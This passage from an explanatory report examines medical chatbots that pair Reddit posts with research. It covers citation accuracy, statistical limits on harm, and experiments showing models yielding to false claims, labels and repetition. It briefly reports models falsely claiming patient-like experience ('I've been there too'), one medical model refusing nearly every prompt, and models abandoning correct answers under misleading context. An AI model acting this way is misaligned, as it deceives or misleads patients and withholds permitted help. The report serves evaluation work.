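| How well the information met their needs | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| How discouraged, stressed or annoyed they felt | 3.4 | 1.9 |

Both changes are large and unlikely to be due to chance, but they don't show how much Evidotes contributed. The first column records how participants remembered their usual browsing, which might include searching while unable to sleep after a diagnosis. The second covers a 25-minute session with a friendly researcher, held in the daytime or evening, for which they received a $20 gift card. People may also rate a new tool generously when the researchers who built it are asking.

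The questions also differed. The first, asked before the session, was how well "anecdotal sources like Reddit" met people's needs, while the later one was about a session that also included research. Access to any research, even an ordinary list of papers, might have raised the score.

The Evidotes study had no control group. The researchers argue that people can't read the same post twice with fresh worries, and that comparing different posts would mix the effect of the tool with the effect of the content. Random assignment would largely solve the second problem because, with enough people, upsetting and reassuring posts would be spread fairly evenly between those with Evidotes and those without it. A third group could see the same papers and posts in separate lists, to test whether pairing them under claims makes a difference.

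Fifteen of the 17 participants agreed that Evidotes gave them information they wanted. The researchers also used software to compare topics, and classed 98.2% of the material as relevant. This was a loose standard, because it included anything that matched the medical condition discussed in the forum. One participant read a post about both epileptic seizures and PNES, seizures that resemble epilepsy but have a different cause. Dive Deeper returned results only for PNES. A topic comparison could count those results as relevant even though they covered only half of what the participant wanted.

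### How patients used papers and posts together

The interviews show what pairing papers with posts adds better than the scores do. Ten participants said Reddit posts led them to research they would otherwise have had to search for. Six found posts made research easier to apply to their own lives. One said that when the scientific evidence "really doesn't tell me too much", the comments tended to give more answers.

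Research papers also changed how people read the posts. Seven participants used them to decide which posts deserved attention, and five used them to draw more general lessons from individual stories. The participant with PCOS had seen people on Reddit recommend changes in diet, but decided not to follow the advice because she found no scientific support for it. She also said that Reddit attracts people with very good or very bad experiences, and that the papers helped her learn about everyone in between.

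That kind of caution is useful, but readers could easily take an empty research section to mean that no support exists. It means only that GPT-4o-mini found none in up to ten papers. A different search might have found a good trial of the same diet.

A full research section can mislead in the opposite way. One participant liked having the scientific side to "back up or balance" the anecdotes, but a paper can also seem to back up a post it doesn't support. If the paper supports a general claim that diet matters in PCOS, a post beneath it about one extreme diet may seem to have scientific backing too. The researchers didn't test whether people became better at telling sound advice from bad. They could do this by including some posts with known errors and asking participants which advice they would follow.

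Seven participants felt that Evidotes gave them the full story of a post. That may be why they found it less overwhelming than endless comments, but it produced an average of only 2.25 claims per use. In about half of those uses, people read the claims without opening any sources, so the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini's summary mattered more than the quality of the quotations underneath.

### Do the quotations support the claims?

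The researchers first used software to compare 621 quotations with their sources, and 601 matched. Counted by claim, 275 of the 293 passed and 15 did not. (The paper gives these as 89% and 11%, but the counts work out at about 94% and 5%, with three claims unaccounted for.)

One doctor then reviewed 70 claims with their citations: 50 chosen at random and the 20 that the software had flagged. The doctor judged 69 of the claims accurate and none harmful. All 50 randomly chosen quotations were fair paraphrases of their sources, but nine of the 20 flagged ones were invalid.

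The doctor found only one inaccurate claim in total, so at least eight of those nine invalid citations must have been attached to accurate claims. The citations were still useless for checking those claims, because someone who opened the link would find either nothing relevant or something different from what Evidotes had quoted.

Even a genuine quotation may not support the claim above it. In the random sample, 43 of the 50 claims were directly supported by their quoted source. Of the other seven, five combined information from several sources, as with Xeloda, and two were only loosely connected to their source. For example, GPT-4o-mini's claim that long-term treatment involves regular monitoring is true, but the source cited was a Reddit discussion of an experimental cell implant for an underactive thyroid.

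With a sample this small, the true share of directly supported claims could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 93%.

Newer models don't necessarily solve this problem. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models to answer 222 questions from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes and to support every claim with an exact quotation. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. The best model, GPT-5-mini, reached 78.3%.

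In most of the failures, the model added something that the quotation didn't support. For example, Claude Opus 5 advised low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation supported the aspirin and the dose but didn't mention the 12th week. Other models applied advice for one group of patients to a wider group, or turned a suggestion into an instruction.

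The missing support was often elsewhere in the text the model had read. When another model searched that text for better quotations, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with support rose to 85.1%. The problem was largely that Claude Opus 5's quotations were too short or incomplete.

These figures aren't directly comparable with Evidotes's 43 out of 50, because Zhang and colleagues required support for every detail. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model released after GPT-4o-mini, scored only 13.2% by their standard, and GPT-4o-mini would probably have scored badly too.

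Some of this is easy to fix. Evidotes prompts for direct quotations but evidently accepts paraphrases. A program could compare each quotation with the source word for word, as Zhang and colleagues did with theirs, and hide any that don't match. When Zhang and colleagues told models that quotations must support every point of a claim, most models improved. A fully supported claim would still be inaccurate, though, if the Reddit post behind it was wrong.

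### What zero harmful claims in 50 can show

The doctor's finding that no claims were harmful sounds reassuring, but this random sample was half the size of the one for the rheumatology chatbots, which could itself easily have missed rare harm. (The 20 flagged citations don't help much here, because they are not typical.) If a share p of all claims is harmful, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 50 is

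(1 − p)⁵⁰

The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058, or about 6%

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives this formula for small trials in which no patient has the side effect of interest. For samples above 30, a simpler version called the rule of three divides 3 by the sample size, which also gives 6%.

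The true rate of harmful claims could be zero, but a rate of 5.8% would mean about 17 harmful claims among the 293 in the study. If harmful claims occurred independently, about one in eight uses of Evidotes would show at least one.

The limit is even higher for particular kinds of claim. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which covers drug safety, notes that the rule of three also works for subgroups. Claims that rest on Reddit alone are probably the riskiest. Even if the sample included ten of them, the exact formula would give an upper limit of 26%.

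When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many people they followed, and for how long. Bali and colleagues had one doctor look at individual claims and did not follow the patients after the session, so they couldn't know whether anyone acted on bad advice.

Reviewing individual claims also misses omissions, which made up most of the severe errors Wu and colleagues found. Sarah might see three accurate claims about metformin's side effects but no warning that sudden, severe leg pain can be a sign of a blood clot.

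Checking all 293 claims would have reduced the upper limit to about 1% if none were harmful. A second doctor's review could also have shown how much such judgements depend on the reviewer. These checks would be worthwhile because Evidotes is available to the public on the Chrome Web Store, whose *Evidotes* page offers a version from May 2025.

### A mode that finds only good news

People who post about a drug are already unrepresentative because they choose whether to write. Focus on Positivity deliberately narrows the selection further by searching Reddit for success stories and PubMed for encouraging findings, so the research no longer balances the posts.

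Readers can learn almost nothing about how well a treatment works from success stories that a program has searched for. Suppose 500 people have posted about a drug. There would be 450 success stories if it helped 90% of them, and 50 if it helped 10%. The program could fill its ten places either way, so Sarah would see much the same panel for an excellent drug as for a poor one.

The stories can still be useful for other purposes, and two participants in the study valued success stories about treatments that had given them side effects. Metformin causes stomach and bowel problems in 20% to 30% of patients, but these often pass with time, or improve if the patient switches to slow-release tablets or takes the drug with meals. A story by somebody who felt sick for a month and then got better could help another patient get through the same problems. But about 5% of patients have severe problems,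 and the same story could lead them to put up with something they should report to a doctor.

CanAnswer's reviewers disagreed about whether developers should hide unhappy stories. Evidotes lets readers choose, and it identifies the panel as showing positive outcomes. One participant said, "If I feel like I'm already overwhelmed, I'll go for Positivity." Five said they had not previously thought of looking for good news to cope with uncertainty. Using the mode this way seems reasonable, especially for people who have already read the frightening posts.

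The paper reports that participants favoured this mode for cancer, where it accounted for 59% of uses. But only one of the 17 had cancer, so this may just be one person's preference.

But readers can choose the positive mode without knowing what it leaves out. Bali and colleagues warn that people who rely on this mode too much could become systematically overoptimistic. They suggest that Evidotes could detect overreliance and recommend Dive Deeper, but they haven't built that feature. A simpler safeguard would be to apply the positive filter only to the Reddit posts. Readers could then always find in the research section how common the serious side effects are and when to call a doctor, even if the stories beside it are cheerful.

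### Real patients and invented experience

A language model can write something that sounds like a patient's experience but isn't based on a real patient. Evidotes at least takes its stories from posts that people can open.

In *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"*, Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied this with questions from people caring for relatives with dementia. They compared replies from two online communities, Reddit's r/Alzheimers and ALZConnected, with replies from three models they had told to respond like a peer. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o-mini and MedGemma, a small medical model from Google.

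Llama sometimes wrote "I've been in similar situations" or "I've been there too". In a forum, a parent or spouse writes those words from experience, which is part of the reason to trust the advice that follows, but Llama has no such experience. A less obvious false claim was "many caregivers have shared with me", which suggests that the model has listened to carers and learned from them.

GPT-4o-mini, the model used in Evidotes, generally avoided such claims and wrote things like "many caregivers share these feelings". Singular first-person pronouns such as "I" and "my" made up 0.2% of its words, compared with 1.7% for Llama and 4.2% for the human replies. MedGemma was the most restrained of the three and mostly acknowledged people's feelings.

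The researchers don't report how often the models invented experience. They had asked for peer-like replies, so an ordinary medical chatbot would probably invent experience less often. Other models or instructions might produce different results. The researchers didn't ask carers whether they noticed or minded the false claims.

Even without invented stories, the models' replies still lack the real experiences that carers share. In one example based on the forum replies, a carer thought turning off the stove would be enough, but their mother found another way to use it. That detail gives another family something specific to check. The models' replies identified dangers such as scams but rarely explained how a sensible precaution had failed. They could reassure somebody who felt guilty about moving a parent into a care home, but couldn't describe having made that decision and how it felt a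 year later.

Goel and colleagues recommend that chatbots help people find real stories, with clear sources, instead of inventing them. Evidotes does roughly this, as long as its quotations are genuine. If any of the nine invalid citations came from Reddit, Evidotes may have attributed to a patient something the patient never wrote. Exact quotations would prevent that, but they can't prove that the poster was telling the truth, or even that a person wrote the post.

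When a story matters to a reader, the links also let them open the thread, see how others responded and ask the writer what happened next. One user of CanAnswer had wanted to do this, but the posts CanAnswer showed had no links.

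## Experiments on what models do when sources disagree

A chatbot might retrieve both the forum post about stopping a blood thinner a week before a colonoscopy and a guideline passage that leaves the decision to the prescriber. If the sources are pooled, the language model has to resolve the contradiction. Some of CanAnswer's reviewers worried about contradictions of this kind.

The closest experiments each cover part of this problem. In some, researchers gave models a single false claim and varied its apparent source. In others, they put a correct and an incorrect document in the same prompt, or attached source labels to conflicting facts. None set a real guideline passage against a real patient post.

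### False claims in hospital notes and Reddit posts

The largest experiment is by a team at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, and appeared in The Lancet Digital Health in February 2026. HealthManagement.org's summary, *accessing llm vulnerability to medical misinformation*, describes how the team tested 20 models on three sets of texts:

- real hospital discharge notes, each with one false recommendation that two doctors had inserted
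- 140 false claims that doctors had picked from more than 760 posts on two public forums
- short invented cases that contained false information

The researchers asked the models to identify anything medically incorrect or fabricated. Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, reports that the models accepted 46.1% of the false claims in discharge notes but only 8.9% of those from Reddit. Across all three sets, the figure was about 32%, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). These rates are high considering that the models had instructions to look for errors, which patients rarely give. (The team's press release, Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, mentions nine models and over a million prompts, while Dennstädt gives 20 models and 3.4 million. The release may describe an earlier version of the study.)

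Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, said that what matters for these models is "less whether a claim is correct than how it is written". The gap between 46.1% and 8.9% doesn't prove this, because the notes and the forum posts contained different false claims. One forum myth involved putting garlic in the rectum, which a model can reject without considering who wrote it. The false lines in the notes were subtler. One recommended cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus, and another recommended dissolving a laxative in hot water to activate its ingredients. The models also rarely accepted the false claims in the invented cases, although doctors had written those too, which suggests that clinical style alone isn't enough to mislead them.

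The researchers' second comparison is better evidence, because they kept the claims the same and changed only the argument for them. The models accepted a claim almost 20 percentage points less often when the researchers added that many people supported it, and more often when they added that "a senior clinician with extensive experience" confirmed it. The clinician's endorsement made little difference to how often the models accepted the forum myths, perhaps because many were too implausible for it to help.

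The averages also hide large differences between models. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while Gemma-3-4b, a small model from Google, accepted over 60%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) averaged more than 45%, and those with more than 30 billion usually stayed below 25%. The Lancet's *Large language models and misinformation* reports that specialised medical models did consistently worse than general ones. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted none of the false claims, but only because it refused to answer almost every prompt.

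### The same questions with different sources

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February and March 2026. The models answered multiple-choice medical questions, first as written and then with one added sentence that made a false claim in support of a wrong option. The researchers randomly chose whether to present the claim as a plain fact, the patient's own belief, or a statement from an authority such as a guideline or discharge note. Random choice makes the questions similar across the three groups, unlike in the Mount Sinai comparison.

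| How the false claim was presented | Correct answers it overturned |
|---|---|
| The patient's own belief or claim | 18.5% |
| A plain statement of fact | 65.2% |
| From an authority, such as a guideline | 69.5% |

False claims about exceptions and cut-off values were the most likely to overturn correct answers, doing so in 64.1% and 60.9% of cases, respectively. This is a concern for guideline chatbots because guidelines contain many exceptions and cut-off values.

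Newer models were still vulnerable to false claims. With more reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 abandoned 36.1% of its correct answers after a single false claim, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned 39.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro abandoned 65.0%. Gemini had been the most accurate model without the false claims, so medical knowledge was not enough to protect it. These figures may be somewhat too high. When a panel of clinicians, students and researchers checked a sample of the questions, they agreed that the original answer was still correct after the false claim in only 84.3% of cases. In the rest, a model that changed its answer may not have made a mistake.

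*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) isolated the effect of the source further by replacing the false medical claim in 8,627 of the same questions with a bare statement that a particular wrong option was correct. GPT-5.4 then chose that option 49% of the time, compared with 21% with the false medical claim. The effect depended heavily on the statement's supposed source. A statement from an authority raised the share of answers with the wrong option by 71 percentage points, an unattributed one by 53, and one from a patient by only 4.

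The bare statement contained no medical reasoning, so GPT-5.4 could judge it only by its source. Labels therefore have a strong effect, and labelling patient posts as such should make a model less likely to repeat their mistakes. But a detailed forum post by someone who stopped a blood thinner and came to no harm is much more persuasive than a patient's unsupported opinion about an exam question, so the rise for real posts could be well above 4 points.

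The companies have released stronger models since, and none of these experiments includes them.

### How a forum claim loses its label

Discounting forum posts protects a model only while the claim still looks like a forum post. For example, a program that summarises posts may turn "I just stopped my blood thinner a week before and was fine" into "Patients stop anticoagulants seven days before colonoscopy." The claim is no safer, but the summary has removed the informal style and the information that it came from one person.

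Two-layer systems like the one for xylazine work this way, since the model that writes the final answer receives summaries instead of posts. In MedMisBench, false claims stated as plain fact overturned about three and a half times as many correct answers as patients' claims did, so a false claim doesn't need a guideline's name on it to mislead a model. Leaving "one patient wrote" out of the summary may be enough to mislead the model. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping each claim's source attached through every step.

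Other false claims are written in clinical language from the start, such as those in the review article that recommended exercise training for long COVID and in the outdated German guideline on JAK inhibitors. Discounting Reddit posts would not help a model reject either one. Discounting every patient's report would also miss useful information, because some patients report things before doctors do, as xylazine users did with sores in the nose.

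Checking a claim is more reliable than judging its style. Zhou and colleagues warned three models that the added information might be false or misleading. This reduced the share of overturned answers by 10 to 14 percentage points but left many mistakes. They also let two Gemini models search the web and check sources on a set of very hard questions. The share of correct answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro abandoned fell from 81.5% to 16.1%, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still abandoned 40.7%. A search can find evidence against a false claim, but the model must still identify which source is right.

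### A right and a wrong document in one prompt

Most of these tests gave the model only false information. Zhou and colleagues also tried giving it a true statement supporting the correct option and a false statement supporting each wrong one. Only 18.7% of correct answers then changed, compared with 51.5% after a single false claim. For GPT-5.4 with more reasoning, the figure was 4.2%.

This suggests that leaving out the guideline is more dangerous than including it alongside posts that contradict it. If every passage in the prompt is a patient post, the model receives only the false claim. If at least one passage comes from a guideline, a strong model will often choose correctly. However, each prompt presented all its statements as coming from the same kind of source, so the test can't measure how often a model would choose a guideline over a patient's post.

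In *HealthContradict*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) collected 920 pairs of real web pages, with the pages in each pair giving opposite answers to a health question, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight. Experts had already established the correct answers from scientific evidence. The models had to answer yes or no, without labels showing which page was more trustworthy.

| Pages in the prompt | GPT-4o's correct answers |
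|---|---|
| None | 77.5% |
| Correct page only | 97.5% |
| Incorrect page only | 64.5% |
| Correct page first, then incorrect | 94.5% |
| Incorrect page first, then correct | 81.1% |

GPT-4o did better with both pages than with none, even in the worse order. But swapping the pages changed its accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, equivalent to 123 of the 920 pairs. Many chatbots order the passages in the prompt by similarity to the question. This would put the colonoscopy post before the guideline, which is the worse order for GPT-4o if the post is wrong.

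The effect varies between models, so a developer can't fix this by always putting the guideline first. GPT-4.1-mini also did better with the correct page first, but by only 4.5 points. The order made almost no difference to Meditron3-8B, a medical model, and a much smaller medical model did better with the correct page last. The developer would have to test the chatbot's model and retest it after every upgrade.

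The yes-or-no format also kept models from telling a patient that the sources disagree and why, which may be the best answer. The 920 pairs covered only 81 questions, so a few questions with many pairs could have affected the results considerably.

### How much harm comes from the contradiction itself

In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) studied disagreements within the medical literature. They took standard questions about 1,476 medicines from official Australian patient leaflets, such as how to use a drug and what its side effects are. Five open models answered the questions from PubMed research abstracts instead of the leaflets. For each question, the researchers selected five abstracts in each of three ways: those that best fitted the question, those that contradicted each other most, and those that contradicted each other least.

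They measured quality mainly by how many words an answer shared with the leaflet. They report that this overlap fell by 18.2% on average when they replaced the best-fitting abstracts with the most contradictory ones, but the scores in their table show a fall of about 12.6%.

The results for the third set of abstracts, which contradicted each other least, make the contradictions look even less important. The average score with this set was already 9.3% below the score with the best-fitting abstracts, about three quarters of the fall seen with the most contradictory ones. The likely reason is that the researchers chose both sets by how much the abstracts contradicted each other instead of how well they fitted the question, so some were probably less relevant.

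Shared words are also a poor measure of accuracy. An answer that tells a patient to take a tablet "with food" when the leaflet's instruction is "without food" would lose very few points. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence of how contradictions affect medical accuracy. The models were also fairly weak by current standards, and the smallest had 0.27 billion parameters.

### Labels can lose to repetition

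Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, directly tested how source labels affect 13 open models. They gave each model two tables that disagreed about a fact, such as when a person was born, and attributed them to different sources, for example a government agency and a social media user. Because the people, places and sources were all fictional, the models could not rely on what they had learned in training.

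The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals. Eleven of the 13 preferred both government sources and newspapers to both named people and social media accounts. The models also tended to favour accounts with more followers. If they treat real posts the same way, showing them a post's popularity could lead them to give popular but inaccurate posts extra weight.

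But repetition could reverse the preference for government sources. When the same table appeared twice, under the names of two different social media users, all 13 models switched to preferring the social media version, with an average shift of 34 percentage points. Showing one user's table twice had nearly the same effect (30 points), even though this added no new source. When the table appeared only once, with both users' names above it, the shift was only 6 points and the models still preferred the government source.

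Repetition therefore had much more influence than the number of people who agreed. This is a problem for pooled sources, because a forum may contain dozens of posts with the same mistake while the guideline gives the correct advice once. A developer could automatically merge similar posts into one passage and note how many people wrote them. Real posts are harder to merge than identical tables, though, and merging posts that are only roughly alike could hide important differences between the writers.

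Instructions were less effective. Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess each source's credibility and not to let repetition influence them, which helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preferences. Training one small model further and prompting it about credibility removed up to 79.2% of the effect of repetition. The models were all from 2024 and 2025, and they had to answer without reasoning step by step. Current models might do better, especially with medical facts they learned in training.

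### ClinicBot's order of priority

Developers can also design the search to account for authority rather than leaving the model to judge it. In *ClinicBot*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) describe a diabetes chatbot, mainly for clinicians, that ranks material by its clinical importance instead of its similarity to the question. Its only source is the American Diabetes Association's 2025 guideline.

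Before anyone asks a question, a program sorts the guideline's contents into three types. The first is formal recommendations, each with a number and a grade for the strength of its evidence. The second is tables of criteria, such as the blood sugar levels that define diabetes. The third is the surrounding text, which includes explanations and advice for particular groups of patients. ClinicBot then answers in four steps:

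1. GPT-4o chooses the section of the guideline that fits the question.
2. The program collects the material from that section, with recommendations first, then tables, then the surrounding text.
3. GPT-4o writes a short answer using only that material.
4. Another check rejects claims without a citation and numbers that don't exactly match the guideline. If the section doesn't contain enough evidence, ClinicBot declines to answer.

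The order seems sensible, since a doctor deciding what to do usually needs the recommendation before the background. But placing advice for particular groups last could hurt patients who are exceptions to a rule. And if GPT-4o selects the wrong section in the first step, ranking within that section can't recover the right recommendation.

The evidence for ClinicBot is thin. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested it on 30 questions and don't report who graded the answers. Their 96% accuracy figure counts 19 fully correct answers and 10 that were correct but incomplete; the remaining answer was wrong. With so few questions, the true share of fully correct answers could plausibly be between about 46% and 78%.

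More importantly, the study didn't compare ClinicBot with a version that ranks passages from the same guideline by similarity, so the results can't show whether the order of priority helped. GPT-4o might have done just as well with the passages in any order, or with no guideline.

The paper's own example contains a mistake. A clinician asks about a 45-year-old man whose fasting blood sugar is 130 mg/dL. ClinicBot answers that this indicates prediabetes and recommends a further test. But the prediabetes range it cites is 100 to 125, and 126 or above is in the diabetes range. The further test might reveal the mistake, but the answer still understates the result.

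ClinicBot's final check would not catch this, because it only compares the numbers with their source, and the guideline does contain 100 to 125. It does not test whether the patient's number falls within that range. A current model would probably get this right, but the example shows that an answer can be wrong even when it cites the best available source and quotes it exactly.

### Why one weight can't suit every question

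ClinicBot ranks parts of one guideline, so it never has to choose between a guideline and a patient. A developer with both in one corpus could combine authority with similarity in a single score:

score = w × similarity + (1 − w) × authority

The weight w is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much similarity counts. Suppose the developer gives guidelines an authority of 1.0 and patient posts 0.2. (These numbers are invented.) For the original question about how to prepare for a colonoscopy and what it feels like, the post had a similarity of 0.96 and the guideline passage had 0.80. With w = 0.7, the scores are

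- patient post: 0.7 × 0.96 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.73
- guideline passage: 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.86

The guideline now ranks first. The post overtakes it only if its lead in similarity, 0.16, outweighs the guideline's lead in authority, 0.8. The two scores are equal when

0.16 × w = 0.8 × (1 − w)

which gives w = 0.8/0.96, or about 0.83. Any weight below that puts the guideline first.

For the question about what the laxative drink tastes like, the post had a similarity of 0.90 and the guideline passage on doses had 0.75. With w = 0.7, the post scores 0.69 and the guideline passage about 0.83, so the patient gets the dosing schedule again, as they did when the developer multiplied every guideline score by 1.25.

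No value of w ranks the right source first on both questions. On the question about taste, the post's lead in similarity is only 0.15, so it ranks first only if w is above 0.8/0.95, or about 0.84. But the guideline ranks first on the original question only if w is below 0.83. Changing the authority values doesn't help, because the post's lead in similarity is smaller on the question about taste, so it always needs a higher w to rank first there.

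With other numbers, one weight might work for both questions. For example, if the guideline passage were unrelated to the experience of a colonoscopy and had a similarity of 0, a post with a similarity of 0.80 would outscore it by 0.62 to 0.30 at w = 0.7. The formula fails when the guideline covers a related subject, which is common because guidelines and patients discuss the same drugs and procedures. The underlying problem is that a post's authority depends on the question, since a patient who drank the laxative yesterday is a good authority on how it tastes but not on what dose to take.

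The formula also can't resolve disagreements between two guidelines. Both have an authority of 1.0, so the one whose wording is closer to the question ranks higher. This matters for ME/CFS, a long-term illness that causes severe exhaustion, because older guidelines recommended gradually increasing exercise and some newer ones advise against it. *ARCagent* (2026) describes a system that detects such conflicts as part of its search. The system scored 95.3% on its developers' own ME/CFS test, 6 percentage points higher than a version that retrieved passages first. The transplant handbooks that Li and colleagues compared pose a similar problem.

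### Choosing the source by the question

The alternative to a single ranking is to decide what kind of question the patient has asked before searching. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) includes a prompt that works roughly this way, although the paper uses it to prepare marking criteria rather than to answer patients. The prompt tells a model to identify the purpose of a question and then write searches for suitable websites, chosen from guideline publishers such as NICE, drug references, patient education sites such as the NHS's, and PubMed. The list includes no forums, but a developer could add one for questions about experience.

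The model that sorts the questions will sometimes make mistakes, and some are much worse than others. Sending a question about taste to the guidelines only gives the patient a dull answer, but the patient could have a stroke if a question about blood thinners goes to the forum. The program should therefore use professional sources whenever it is unsure or the answer could change what somebody does about their treatment.

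Some questions are hard to sort because the medical part is only implied. "Did anyone else find the morning dose too disgusting to finish?" sounds like a request for other people's stories, and posts about chilling the drink might help. But the person asking may be about to leave half the dose unfinished. A chatbot should search both sources and start with the guideline's advice on what to do if they can't finish the drink, including when to call the clinic. The posts should appear separately below.
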